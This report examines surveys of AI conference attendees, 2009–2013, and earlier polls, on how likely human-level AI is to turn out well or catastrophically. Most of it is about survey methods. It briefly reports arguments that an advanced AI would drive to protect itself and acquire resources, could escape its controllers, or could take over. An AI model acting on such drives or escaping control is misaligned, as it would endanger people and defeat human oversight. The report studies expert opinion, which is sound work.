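# Surveys of AI and AGI conference attendees on catastrophic outcomes, 2009 to 2013

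## Why researchers polled AI conferences about catastrophe

Between 2009 and 2013, small teams of researchers ran four surveys that asked people in artificial intelligence how good or bad the arrival of human-level AI would be for humanity. Three of the surveys went only to people who had attended a conference. The fourth also went to members of the Greek AI association and to the 100 most-cited living AI authors. The best-known figure, a mean probability of 18% for an "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" outcome, comes from the fourth survey. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected its 170 responses and analysed them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

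All four questionnaires included an outcome question, meaning one on how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity, alongside questions on when such AI would arrive.

### A minority pursuit

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can handle the broad range of tasks humans can, unlike a program built for one job such as playing chess. The research community and conference series that pursue it are also called AGI. General intelligence in a machine was the AI field's original goal in the 1950s, but by 2009 most AI researchers worked on narrower problems. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) wrote in *How long until human-level AI?* that human-level AI received "only a fraction of the field's efforts", and Müller and Bostrom described the researchers who pursued it directly as a small minority.

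Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the history of AI forecasts in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, dated the peak of the hype to 1956–1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early optimism had failed so visibly. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about commercial "expert systems" for narrow purposes.

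Müller and Bostrom reasoned that a human-level machine, if people can build one, might build a more capable machine, and so on until the result was superintelligence, which they described to their respondents as machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. The worry is that people might then be unable to correct or stop a system whose aims conflicted with theirs. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Two of the four questionnaires used the phrase without defining it.

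### Asking experts when there are no data

An insurer can count house fires. Nobody can count past arrivals of AGI, so anyone who wants a number has to ask for opinions. Expert elicitation is the orderly way of doing so: a researcher picks specialists, defines an event or a quantity, and asks each specialist for a probability, or for a range with stated odds. At the 2009 AGI conference, for instance, respondents gave a best estimate for when AI would reach each of several milestones, together with dates for 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confidence, as AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* records. (AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI that keeps summaries of such polls.)

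The method came from climate research. Baum and colleagues adapted their questionnaire from several earlier elicitations, mainly a 2006 study in which Granger Morgan, Peter Adams and David Keith collected expert judgements on how airborne particles affect the climate. Seth Baum had held a 2008 fellowship in research on global environmental change. The comparison is limited because climate scientists can base their judgements about airborne particles on measurements and physical models, and later measurements can prove them wrong, while AGI researchers in 2009 had no existing AGI to study.

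Muehlhauser expected experts to be poor at forecasting human-level AI, based on research on expert performance. He also cited a large review of past technology forecasts in which extrapolation from quantitative trends usually beat expert judgement. Forecasters can at least extrapolate trends, such as the falling price of computing, to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, but they have no obvious trend for whether the result will be good or bad, so they have to rely on judgement and argument.

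Researchers also had to decide who counted as a specialist. Very few people worked on human-level AI, and many of them met at the AGI conferences, so a conference was an easy and obvious place to find them. AI Impacts acknowledges in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) that AGI researchers probably have the most relevant expertise, but warns that people who choose a project tend to be unusually optimistic about it.

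This report often refers to means and medians. The mean is the ordinary average, and the median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, 0%, 5%, 5% and 80%, the median is 5% but the mean is 18%, almost entirely because of the person who answered 80%. A mean of 18% is therefore not the share of respondents who expect a catastrophe, and it may not match anyone's answer. The mean and median can differ widely in practice. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which human-level performance would be as likely as not, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because some respondents chose very late years and the form accepted any year up to 5000.

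The response rate is the share of people asked who answered, so 170 answers from 549 people is a rate of 31%. Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from those who don't. If 40 out of 100 people answer with a mean of 20%, and the other 60 would have given a mean of 5%, the published figure is 20% but the mean for the whole group is 11%. Self-selection means that people choose to enter a sample, here by going to a conference and then filling in the form. If 50 of 1,000 AI researchers worry about AGI, and 40 of those 50 attend a meeting of 80 people, the worried make up 5% of the field but half of the meeting. Even if everyone at the meeting answered, the survey would still overrepresent them.

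### Polls before 2009

Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who later directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, asked computer scientists about catastrophe almost four decades before the AGI surveys. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, used archives to trace his questionnaire to a meeting of ten men, most of them machine intelligence researchers, at Lake Como in June 1972. Michie had convened them to discuss the social implications of their work, and gave each two copies of the questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. He asked when machines would approximate adult human intelligence, whether human intellectual and cultural life would waste away, gain or stay the same, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". The background reading included a 1960s paper by Jack Good, a friend of Michie's from the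 codebreaking years, on the first "ultraintelligent" machine and the possibility that it would make the human race redundant.

Michie then sent the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the results in a few sentences and a graph. Of those who answered the takeover question, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life, so either a fair number had both high hopes and serious worries, or the worried ones skipped one of the questions. Michie did not say how many people answered the takeover question. The answers can be compared only loosely with the later percentages, because one person might use "substantial"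 to mean 5% and another to mean 50%.

Michie called the answers "samples of subjective opinion", the best available without an objective basis for prediction. Powell is more critical of the whole approach. The psychologist Richard Gregory, whose paper had helped to win funding for the Lake Como meeting, held that the social consequences of intelligent machines were moral questions that could not be resolved by tallying outcomes. Michie's group still turned to forecasting, and Powell sees a parallel in the way people now cite surveys about the future to justify attention to extreme outcomes. This criticism applies more to treating a poll as a measurement of the risk than to using one only to find out what specialists think.

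The polling then stopped for decades. The AI Impacts list of surveys on the timing of human-level AI has no entry between Michie's poll and one from 2005. Two more surveys soon followed, both known for their questions on timing.

The first poll took place in July 2006 at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years since the summer workshop that launched the field. The audience voted live with wireless devices. The organisers never published the results, but Müller, who had attended, later obtained them with Bostrom. They covered 12 multiple-choice questions on the first day, 17 on the second and 10 on the third. Müller and Bostrom printed three from the first day, all about timing. Asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, 50 of 123 voters (41%) said more than 50 years, another 50 said never, and 23 said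 within 50 years. It is unclear whose opinions these were. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014), Muehlhauser suspected that many of the voters were students, and that some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness.

Bruce Klein, a futurist, ran the other poll online in 2007. Klein asked one question, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?", and received 888 responses. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* reports that about half named a date before 2050, but could establish only that the respondents were "friends" of some kind. At the time, Klein worked with Novamente, an AI company, and with the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the effects of smarter-than-human AI, which gives some idea of who was likely to see the poll and why such a large sample settles so little. The two polls worded their questions differently, but 41% of the AI@50 audience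 answered "never" while about half of Klein's respondents named a date before 2050, a gap wide enough to suggest that the choice of whom to ask mattered a good deal.

### Who ran the surveys and what they wanted to know

Baum ran the 2009 survey with Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher and the chairman of Novamente, and Ted Goertzel. Their stated purpose was to understand how viable the goal of human-level AI was. In a popular summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), they wrote that they went to the AGI conference because its participants were the experts most involved in building such systems. They knew of two earlier studies, AI@50 and Klein's, but neither gave them a precedent for a question about outcomes. They included one because, on current knowledge, they found it hard to discount the science-fiction scenario of machines that turn on humanity. They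 also concluded from their results that the prospect of AGI in the near future was no longer "a fringe belief".

Bostrom approached the subject as a question of risk. In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute issued a "Global Catastrophic Risks Survey" by Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg, which appears in *link dump future of humanity institute technical reports*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In January 2011 the two handed out a paper form at the institute's conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) describes it as an informal poll of the participants' views. Later that year Ben Goertzel and the writer James Barrat emailed two questions to people who had attended the AGI-11 conference, one on timing and one on outcome. *AGI-11 survey* (Mills, 2018) reports 60 answers from more than 200 registrations.

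By 2012 Müller and Bostrom thought a new survey was worthwhile because earlier polls had covered small samples of particular groups, sometimes with methodological problems. They kept their wording close to the older questionnaires so that readers could compare answers over time, and told respondents that the results would go into Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. They still argued from the results that research into the impact of superintelligence should begin before it was too late.

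The people who designed these surveys were mostly participants in the debate, and they disagreed with one another. In a review essay on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) wrote that Bostrom saw advanced AI as potentially a major existential risk and thought its development called for heavy regulation. Goertzel was trying to build the technology. Around 2010, both had an interest in showing that AGI deserved serious attention, at a time when most of the field gave it little.

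The table lists the surveys in order. The "five-option question" asks respondents to divide 100% among extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. The 2009 question mentions the Turing test, which a machine passes if it can hold a conversation well enough to be taken for a human. The last four rows show the groups in the 2012–2013 survey, which Müller and Bostrom ran online. They counted anyone who belonged to two groups once in each, so the 170 responses come from somewhat fewer than 170 people.

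| Survey | Date | Place or group | Responses | Type of outcome question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, Baum and colleagues | March 2009 | AGI conference, Washington DC | 21 | Probability of a "negative-to-humanity" outcome if an AGI passes the Turing test, for three possible developers |
| Winter Intelligence, Sandberg and Bostrom | 16 January 2011 | Future of Humanity Institute conference, Oxford | 35 | Five-option question |
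| AGI-11, Barrat and Goertzel | 2011, after the conference | AGI-11 attendees, by email | 60 | True or false: AGI will be a net positive event for humankind |
| PT-AI, Müller and Bostrom | November 2012 | Attendees of a 2011 philosophy of AI conference in Thessaloniki | 43 | Five-option question |
| AGI, Müller and Bostrom | About ten days after the December 2012 meeting | Attendees of the two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 | Five-option question |
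| EETN, Müller and Bostrom | April 2013 | Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | Five-option question |
| TOP100, Müller and Bostrom | May 2013 | The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 | Five-option question |

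## The 2009 survey at the AGI-09 conference

The second AGI conference, AGI-09, ran from 6 to 9 March 2009 in Arlington, Virginia. Goertzel (2009), in *Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence*, put the attendance at 100. Most attendees came from universities, and the rest included people from Google, General Electric and AT&T, founders of AI start-ups, and independent researchers. According to the abstract of the *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, the organisers received 67 papers for what was then the only major conference series devoted wholly to building AI with human-level general intelligence.

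Catastrophe was an ordinary topic at AGI-09. Registration included a workshop on the last day about the social effects of success in AGI research. The advertised programme, *The Future of AI*, included a talk called "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All" and a debate called "Artilect War or Utopia?" (an artilect is an artificial intellect). In the call for papers, the organisers asked whether smarter-than-human robots could take power and dominate society. They also complained that the entertainment industry had given the public a "highly skewed view" of AI.

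### The 21 respondents

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at the conference with a paper questionnaire. Eleven were academics in AI or allied fields, including six PhD students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. Three led research at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations. Two were researchers at major corporations, one was a senior administrator at a non-profit, and one was a software patent attorney. Seventeen said they were actively doing AI research. In their magazine summary, Goertzel and colleagues called the group "leading specialists", which is generous given that six were still students, though they added that all 21 had thought about AGI a good deal beforehand.

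Müller and Bostrom, in their review of earlier polls, list the response rate as unknown. The 21 respondents were about a fifth of the 100 attendees, and the organisers had announced in AGI-09's *Preliminary Call for Papers* that they would admit no more than 150, but the response rate depends on how many people were asked. It would be 84% if the researchers handed out 25 forms and 21% if they gave one to every attendee. The researchers may also have approached people they already regarded as experts. This is normal in expert elicitation, including the kind of climate study from which they adapted their questionnaire, but it would make the sample depend on their choices as well as on who was willing to answer.

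The form was not anonymous, which let the researchers add follow-up questions for individual respondents. Some of the more detailed comments may have come from these questions. The lack of anonymity could also have affected how frank people were. Ben Goertzel, one of the three people who would read the answers, chaired both the conference and Novamente, one of its sponsors, and worked on an open-source AGI project called OpenCog. Knowing he would read their answers, researchers who thought building AGI was dangerous might have softened their criticism, or might have been more willing to express it.

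### The three-developer question

Most of the questionnaire was about how and when people would build AGI. Respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, passing a third-grade exam, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing human intelligence. They also gave their views on technical approaches and on the effect of massive funding. For the Turing test, the median estimates were a 10% chance by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 90% chance by 2075.

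For the outcome question, respondents had to imagine that an AGI had become the first to pass the Turing test. They then considered three possible developers in turn:

- an open-source project, which publishes its code for anyone to use or change
- the United States military
- a private company focused on profit

Respondents gave a separate probability of a "negative-to-humanity" outcome for each developer. For example, a respondent could answer 20% for the open-source project, 60% for the military and 40% for the company. The three percentages did not have to add up to 100%, because each applied to a different hypothetical scenario.

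The sources are less clear about how bad the outcome had to be. AI Impacts, whose page links to the questionnaire, says the question was about a "strongly negative-to-humanity" outcome. The magazine summary and the caption of the relevant chart in the journal article omit "strongly". AI Impacts was listing the contents of the form, so respondents probably did see the word, and the researchers probably dropped it when they wrote up the results. A February 2010 post on the technology news forum Slashdot, *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, used even looser wording, "an outcome that's bad for humanity".

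The missing word matters because people can call an outcome bad without calling it a disaster. One respondent predicted that within thirty years computers could do virtually all the work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers "for pennies an hour", and that AGI would probably eliminate almost all of today's decently paying jobs. Another imagined societies welcoming AGI as a source of great wealth, better health and early retirement for everyone. Goertzel and colleagues discussed both comments under impacts "other than the catastrophic" and called the loss of jobs disruptive but not necessarily bad. They therefore seem to have understood the negative outcome as a catastrophe or something close to one. Even "strongly negative" could include outcomes well short of extinction, such as a dictatorship that uses AGI to stay in power or a war that most people survive.

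Passing the Turing test was also a loosely defined condition. Some respondents asked which version of the test the researchers meant, and the researchers told them to think of a one-hour conversation, since a chatbot might get through a five-minute one by tricks. Respondents could still imagine very different machines. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier for an AI than the Turing test, because to pass as human it would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". On that view, a machine that passes is already ahead of most human scientists. A respondent who took the test to mean ordinary conversation would have been judging the danger from a much weaker system. Later readers disagreed about what the researchers had in mind. AI Impacts thinks they meant normal social conversation, while Müller and Bostrom took them to assume that the test captures all intelligent human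 behaviour.

### What the respondents answered

Goertzel and colleagues wrote that opinions "diverged wildly". Four of the 21 respondents put the chance of a negative outcome above 60% no matter who developed the AGI. Only four gave the same figure for all three developers. The rest thought the risk depended on the developer, but they disagreed about which developers were more dangerous.

These may or may not be the same four people. Someone who answered 70% three times belongs to both groups, while someone who answered 65%, 90% and 70% belongs only to the first. In the journal article, Baum and colleagues plotted each person's separate answers for the open-source project, the military and the company. They listed respondents in the same order as in their chart of timing estimates, so readers can compare each person's answers across the two charts. They concluded that the experts had no consensus.

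Wide disagreement is unsurprising given the arguments in circulation at the time. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, described two opposite positions, both of which had a representative on the AGI-09 workshop programme. Hugo de Garis, one of the two debaters, held that a vastly superhuman mind would almost certainly not care about human benefit, and compared its likely behaviour with the way humans exploit less intelligent creatures. Mark Waser, who gave a talk on ethics for self-improving machines, held that greater intelligence brings greater cooperation, citing evolutionary and human history and the economic advantages of cooperating.

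If either position is right, the developer hardly matters to how the AGI itself behaves. A respondent who firmly agreed with de Garis would give three high figures, and one who agreed with Waser and did not worry about misuse would give three low ones. Only four respondents gave identical figures, which suggests that most were somewhere in between and thought the developer could affect the outcome. The evidence is weak, though, because 90%, 92% and 95% also count as different figures.

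Four people above 60% is still a lot for a small group made up mostly of AI researchers. Most respondents doubted that massive funding would speed up AGI much, and Goertzel and colleagues called these doubts "very likely sincere" because the respondents were the people who stood to gain most from the money. A similar argument is harder to make for the four pessimists. AGI researchers had little to gain from calling their own work dangerous, but four of the 21 respondents were not actively doing AI research, and the published counts do not show whether any of them were among the pessimists. Some people may also have come to the conference because the risks worried them. Goertzel and colleagues also took the comments to show that hope for a very good outcome motivated much AGI research. In the AGI-11 poll two years later, about 85% of respondents expected AGI to benefit humankind, as Mills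 reports.

### Fear of the AI and fear of its owners

Several respondents worried more about the AGI itself, while others worried more that the humans who controlled it could misuse it.

On the danger from the AGI itself, Goertzel and Pitt cite the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's argument that any advanced AI would very likely have certain basic drives, such as protecting itself and acquiring resources. These drives could put it in conflict with people even if nobody had designed it to do harm. With misuse, the danger comes from the owners whose instructions the system follows. They also mention an argument that misuse may be the greater danger, because someone with bad intentions could use an AGI that was only moderately advanced.

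The three-developer question combines the two dangers in one number. Suppose two respondents both answer 50% for the US military. One thinks there is a 45% chance that commanders will misuse the AGI and a 5% chance that it will escape their control. The other reverses those figures. The first would want to keep AGI away from the military, while the second would want research on controlling AGI, whoever builds it.

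If a respondent gives 20% for the open-source project and 60% for the military, the extra 40 points could reflect fear of how people would use the AGI, or a belief that the military's system would be less safe. The AGI passes the same test in both scenarios, but the developer can still affect its safety. Goertzel and Pitt argue that many outside programmers can find flaws in published code, and that a closed project rarely gets the same level of criticism. A respondent who agreed with them might give the military a higher figure because its AGI would contain more undiscovered mistakes, without expecting anyone to misuse it.

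Equal answers are just as hard to interpret. They might come from someone who thinks AGI is dangerous in anybody's hands, or from someone who worries only about misuse and thinks no developer could prevent it. Terrorists could use an open-source project's code to build something destructive. Goertzel and Pitt argued that secrecy is not reliable protection either, because outsiders could subvert the group's leaders or use force, and a member could defect. They thought the open approach was probably better, but they called this an intuition and thought it impossible to balance the risks rigorously. Since they had written a paper on the subject and still could not put numbers on the comparison, the respondents' three percentages were probably rough guesses.

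### Why the survey gives no overall probability

To combine one respondent's three answers into an overall probability of a bad outcome, one would also need to know how likely that respondent thought each developer was to get there first. The calculation would be:

P(bad) = P(bad if open source) × P(open source first) + P(bad if military) × P(military first) + P(bad if company) × P(company first)

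If the respondent who answered 20%, 60% and 40% thinks the open-source project has a 50% chance of being first, the military 10% and the company 40%, the overall probability is 10% + 6% + 16% = 32%. If the chances are instead 10%, 60% and 30%, it is 2% + 36% + 12% = 50%. A plain average of the three answers is 40%, but that assumes each developer is equally likely to be first, which few people would believe. Neither the magazine summary nor AI Impacts' list of the questions covers who would be first. The three scenarios also leave out university laboratories and every government except that of the United States. Müller and Bostrom avoided this problem in their later survey by asking about the impact of advanced AI without naming a developer.

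Even with those chances filled in, the result would apply only if an AGI passed the Turing test. Someone who thought this had a 70% chance of ever happening would multiply 32% by 0.7 to get about a 22% chance that an AGI passes and things then go badly.

Anyone who knew the result only from the magazine summary or Slashdot also couldn't work out the average answer, because the counts given there are compatible with almost any average. If the other 17 respondents had all answered close to zero, the mean for each developer could have been as low as about 11%. If they had all answered 100% for two developers and 60% for the third, and the four pessimists had answered 100% for all three, the mean across all the answers would have been about 89%.

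Four out of 21 is 19%, close to the 18% from Müller and Bostrom's survey, but the 19% is a share of respondents and the 18% is a mean probability. The 19% is also imprecise. Even if the 21 respondents had been a random sample from a large population of AGI researchers, a 95% confidence interval for the share with such views would run from about 5% to 42%.

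## The two conference polls of 2011

Respondents in 2009 could give only the probability of a negative outcome. Someone who gave a 60% chance of one if the US military created the first AGI might have expected the outcome to be very good or roughly neutral in the other 40% of cases. In January 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked about good outcomes as well. Later that year, James Barrat and Ben Goertzel asked for much less detail, using a single true-or-false statement about whether AGI would be a net benefit.

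### The Winter Intelligence poll

Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 paper forms at the Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford on 16 January 2011. They put the response rate at about 41%, which implies that about 85 people could have answered. Unlike the 2009 researchers, they told participants that their answers would be anonymous.

Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from business and other academic subjects, including neuroscience, physics, literature and sustainable development. Less than a quarter of the sample worked mainly in AI, whereas 17 of the 21 respondents in 2009 had said they were actively doing AI research.

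Most respondents had thought about the subject before. They rated their prior interest on five levels, from "Not at all" to "Major research focus", and the average was 3.75, just below the fourth level, "Minor research focus / sustained study". According to AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, they were split roughly evenly among the top three levels. An exactly even split would have averaged 4, so a few people probably chose a lower level.

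Sandberg and Bostrom defined a human-level machine intelligence as one that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that require scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This is much harder than conversing convincingly for an hour. The median estimates were a 10% chance of such a machine by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. Two of the 35 respondents implied that it would never exist.

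For the outcome question, respondents wrote probabilities for the "ultimate consequences" of creating human-level machine intelligence in five boxes, ranging from extremely good to "Extremely bad/existential catastrophe".

The slash in the last label is ambiguous. Sandberg and Bostrom may have used "extremely bad" to mean an existential catastrophe, or they may have wanted the box to cover lesser disasters too. They also did not specify for whom the consequences would be good or bad. A respondent who regarded intelligent machines as worthy successors to human beings could have called a future without people extremely good, though the mention of existential catastrophe probably discouraged that reading. Müller and Bostrom later kept nearly the same five options but asked about the impact "on humanity, in the long run". The 2011 paper form also did not check that a respondent's percentages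 added up to 100%, whereas Müller and Bostrom's online form displayed the running total in red until it reached 100%.

The question named no developer, so respondents had to weight the danger from each possible developer by its chance of being first. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about those chances separately. Respondents rated industry, academia and the military or government most likely, with no statistically significant difference among the three, and generally gave lower probabilities to open-source projects and small groups. The 2009 survey lacked the probabilities needed to weight its answers this way. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures come from different people, who were thinking about a more capable machine, so combining them with the 2009 answers would not give an estimate held by anyone in either group.

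Respondents also differed about what kind of machine would first reach human level. Of the 32 who answered this question, eight thought it would most likely be a whole brain emulation (a working copy of a brain in software), twelve expected a design substantially inspired by biology, and twelve expected something completely artificial. An emulation might have human motives, while a completely artificial machine could have aims quite unlike ours, so two people who both wrote 30% in the last box may have feared very different things.

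### Two camps or mixed feelings

Sandberg and Bostrom described the answers to the outcome question as bimodal, with more weight on extremely good and extremely bad outcomes than on milder ones. Many individual respondents had given strong weight to both extremes, so Sandberg and Bostrom rejected the explanation that the audience was divided into enthusiasts and pessimists.

Group averages cannot distinguish these two situations. The table shows two invented groups of four people. In the first, A and B are confident that things will go well, and C and D are confident that they will go badly. In the second, everyone is unsure which will happen.

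| Respondent | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| B | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 65% |
| D | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 75% |
| **Mean of A–D** | **40%** | **10%** | **5%** | **10%** | **35%** |
| E | 45% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| F | 35% | 15% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
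| G | 40% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| H | 40% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| **Mean of E–H** | **40%** | **10%** | **5%** | **10%** | **35%** |

The averages are identical, but the first group's depends more on who attended. Without C and D, its mean for the worst outcome would have dropped from 35% to zero, while removing any two people from the second group would move the mean by at most 2.5 points. The groups also differ in what might change their minds. A and D disagree, and each presumably has arguments that the other rejects. E and H agree almost completely, but they have no way to tell which of two futures they are heading for.

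The real respondents were probably a mixture. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote only that "many" gave strong weight to both extremes, and they also mentioned "great disagreement and uncertainty" about whether the consequences would be catastrophic.

A respondent could consistently give high probabilities to both extremes. A machine that could do virtually all cognitive work, including scientific research, would give great power to whoever controlled it, or would hold that power itself if nobody did. People could use that power to cure diseases and end poverty, but it could also destroy humanity. The outcome would be more or less neutral only if the machine had little effect or its benefits and harms roughly canceled out. A respondent who found both unlikely could be fairly sure that the effect would be enormous without knowing whether it would be good or bad.

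One participant suggested that extremely good and extremely bad consequences might coexist, in the form of great benefits and an extraordinary need for control. The five boxes cannot record this view, because the probabilities only make sense if exactly one of the outcomes happens. A participant who held it might have split the probability between the two extremes, giving the same answers as someone who expected one extreme or the other, but not both.

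The pattern has since appeared in a much larger group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 64% of participants in a 2023 survey gave both extremes a probability above zero. This condition is much weaker than "strong weight", since 1% at each end would satisfy it.

It is harder to say how much weight the Oxford respondents put on catastrophe, because Sandberg and Bostrom's text gives no average for any of the five outcomes. Sandberg and Bostrom presented the answers as a chart and noted that the two extremes received more weight than the outcomes in between, but they did not say which extreme received more. The poll therefore has no printed figure to compare with the 18% from the 2012–2013 survey, even though the two questions are very similar. In a blog summary posted under the name Anders3 (2011), *When will we get our robot overlords?*, Sandberg wrote that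 participants "often gave significant probability" to very good and very bad outcomes, a phrase as vague as "substantial" in Michie's poll.

### Professional groups and correlations

Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the respondents into four groups: philosophers, people in AI and robotics, other computer scientists and software engineers, and people from business or other academic subjects. They then ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than the variation within each group would explain. They found no significant differences in views on the outcome, who would develop the machine, or what type of machine it would be. They again found none when they combined the four groups into two, one for AI and computer science and one for everyone else.

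This is weak evidence that the professions agreed, because the groups were so small. Suppose the probabilities for the worst outcome had a standard deviation of 25 points within each group, so a typical answer was roughly 25 points from the group's average. The difference between the six philosophers and the eight people in AI and robotics would then have been statistically significant only if their averages were about 29 points apart. Two combined groups of 16 and 19 would still have needed a gap of about 17 points. A poll of this size could easily have missed a gap like the one Müller and Bostrom later saw between their theoretical and technical groups.

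Self-selection may also help explain why the professions agreed. A philosopher who chooses to attend a conference on machine intelligence may have more in common with the AI researchers there than with other philosophers. Anders3 remarked that people who answer such surveys seem to have "a fairly similar mental model", and the technical report called the audience "an already self-selected group".

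One question asked respondents to estimate the chance that IBM's computer Watson would beat two human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in mid-February, so their answers could be checked within weeks. Estimates ranged from 30% to 90%, with a median of 64.5%. Philosophers were the most sceptical, with a median of 50%, and general academics the most confident, with 70%, but this difference wasn't significant either. Watson won, as most respondents had thought more likely than not, but a single match can't establish whether 64.5% was a good estimate or too low. It is even weaker evidence of how well they could judge the long-run consequences of a machine that did not exist.

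Sandberg and Bostrom also looked for correlations between answers. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two sets of answers have no straight-line relationship and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. The form produced 17 variables, which make 136 pairs (the report's footnote gives 120, apparently a slip). Six or seven of those pairs would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance alone, so Sandberg and Bostrom applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons to make even one false positive unlikely.

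Three correlations passed the stricter test. The largest was 0.8: respondents who gave a later year for a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence tended to assign a higher probability to a neutral outcome. Perhaps people who expect slow progress also expect society to have time to adjust, or doubt that the machine will be very powerful when it comes.

A few respondents with unusual answers could have produced much of this result. Half of the 10% dates fell between 2020 and 2030, but the latest was 2080, excluding answers of "never". Suppose 34 respondents give dates that average 2026, with a standard deviation of six years, and probabilities of a neutral outcome that average 10%, with a standard deviation of eight points. If the two are uncorrelated, adding one person who answers 2080 and 90% neutral raises the correlation to about 0.7. The Bonferroni correction adjusts for the number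 of comparisons, so it does not protect against the influence of a single respondent.

The second correlation, at 0.64, was between the chance that an open-source project would be first and the chance of an extremely good outcome. Respondents gave one set of outcome probabilities covering all developers, so the correlation only establishes that people who rated open source's chances highly also tended to be hopeful. Some may have thought open development safer, and Goertzel and Pitt argued along those lines a year later, but an enthusiast for open-source software might also be optimistic about both. The 2009 question addressed this issue more directly because it was about how dangerous an AGI from an open-source project would be.

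The remaining correlation, 0.66, was between neutral outcomes and the chance that some "other" kind of developer would be first. It is hard to interpret because respondents wrote in answers for "other" as different as the finance industry and an accident in a narrow AI project.

None of the three correlations that passed the corrected test involved the box for existential catastrophe. Fear of catastrophe may still have been related to other answers, because with 35 complete forms, a correlation had to reach about 0.56 to pass. If people who expected the machine sooner were moderately more worried about it, the analysis would probably have missed this.

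### The true-or-false poll after AGI-11

AGI-11 took place in Mountain View, California, from 3 to 6 August 2011. The organisers described it in *The Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* as a gathering of academic and industry researchers whose work aimed directly at AGI. Afterwards, Barrat and Goertzel emailed the participants two questions. Barrat, an unlikely partner for an AGI developer like Goertzel, published a book in 2013 about the danger that AGI might exterminate the human race.

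Mills, working from a write-up in *h+* magazine, reports that all 60 people who replied answered both questions. There were more than 200 registrations, so the response rate was below 30%. For the first question, respondents chose the period in which they expected AGI to be "effectively implemented". Nearly half chose the years before 2030, and nearly 90% chose some time before 2100. The second was a statement that AGI "will be a net positive event for humankind", which they could mark only "True" or "False". About 85%, or roughly 51 people, chose "True", and about nine chose "False".

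Both questions contained the phrase "however I define it", which avoided an argument over definitions but let respondents answer about different kinds of machine. One person might call AGI a net benefit while thinking of a capable assistant, and another might disagree while thinking of a superintelligence.

The larger problem is that a true-or-false answer doesn't show how likely the respondent thinks the other possibility is. A respondent might put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the chance of a very good outcome at 70%. That person should answer "True" to "I believe that AGI will be a net positive event" if the statement means that a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, but "False" if it means being confident, say 90% sure, of a good outcome.

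The respondent might instead weigh the gain against the loss. If the good outcome has a value of +100 and the catastrophe −100, the expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = +40, so the answer is "True". If the catastrophe has a value of −1,000, the expected value is 70 − 300 = −230, and the answer is "False". With these probabilities, the answer changes once the loss is more than about 2.3 times the gain. Many people would say that human extinction outweighs any benefit by much more than that, but someone who expects AGI to end disease and ageing might not.

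Suppose the eight invented respondents in the table answer the true-or-false question with "True" whenever they find a good outcome more likely than a bad one. In the divided group, A and B answer "True" and C and D answer "False", so 50% answer "True". In the torn group, all four answer "True", because each gives 50% to the two good boxes and 45% to the two bad ones. Yet everyone in the torn group sees at least a 30% chance of the worst outcome, and the two groups have the same averages. If the AGI-11 participants resembled the many people in Oxford who gave strong weight to both extremes, a large majority could have answered "True" despite considerable fear of a bad outcome.

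Survey answers confirm that optimists can be worried. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 48.4% of the participants who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most of those people would presumably have called Barrat and Goertzel's statement true.

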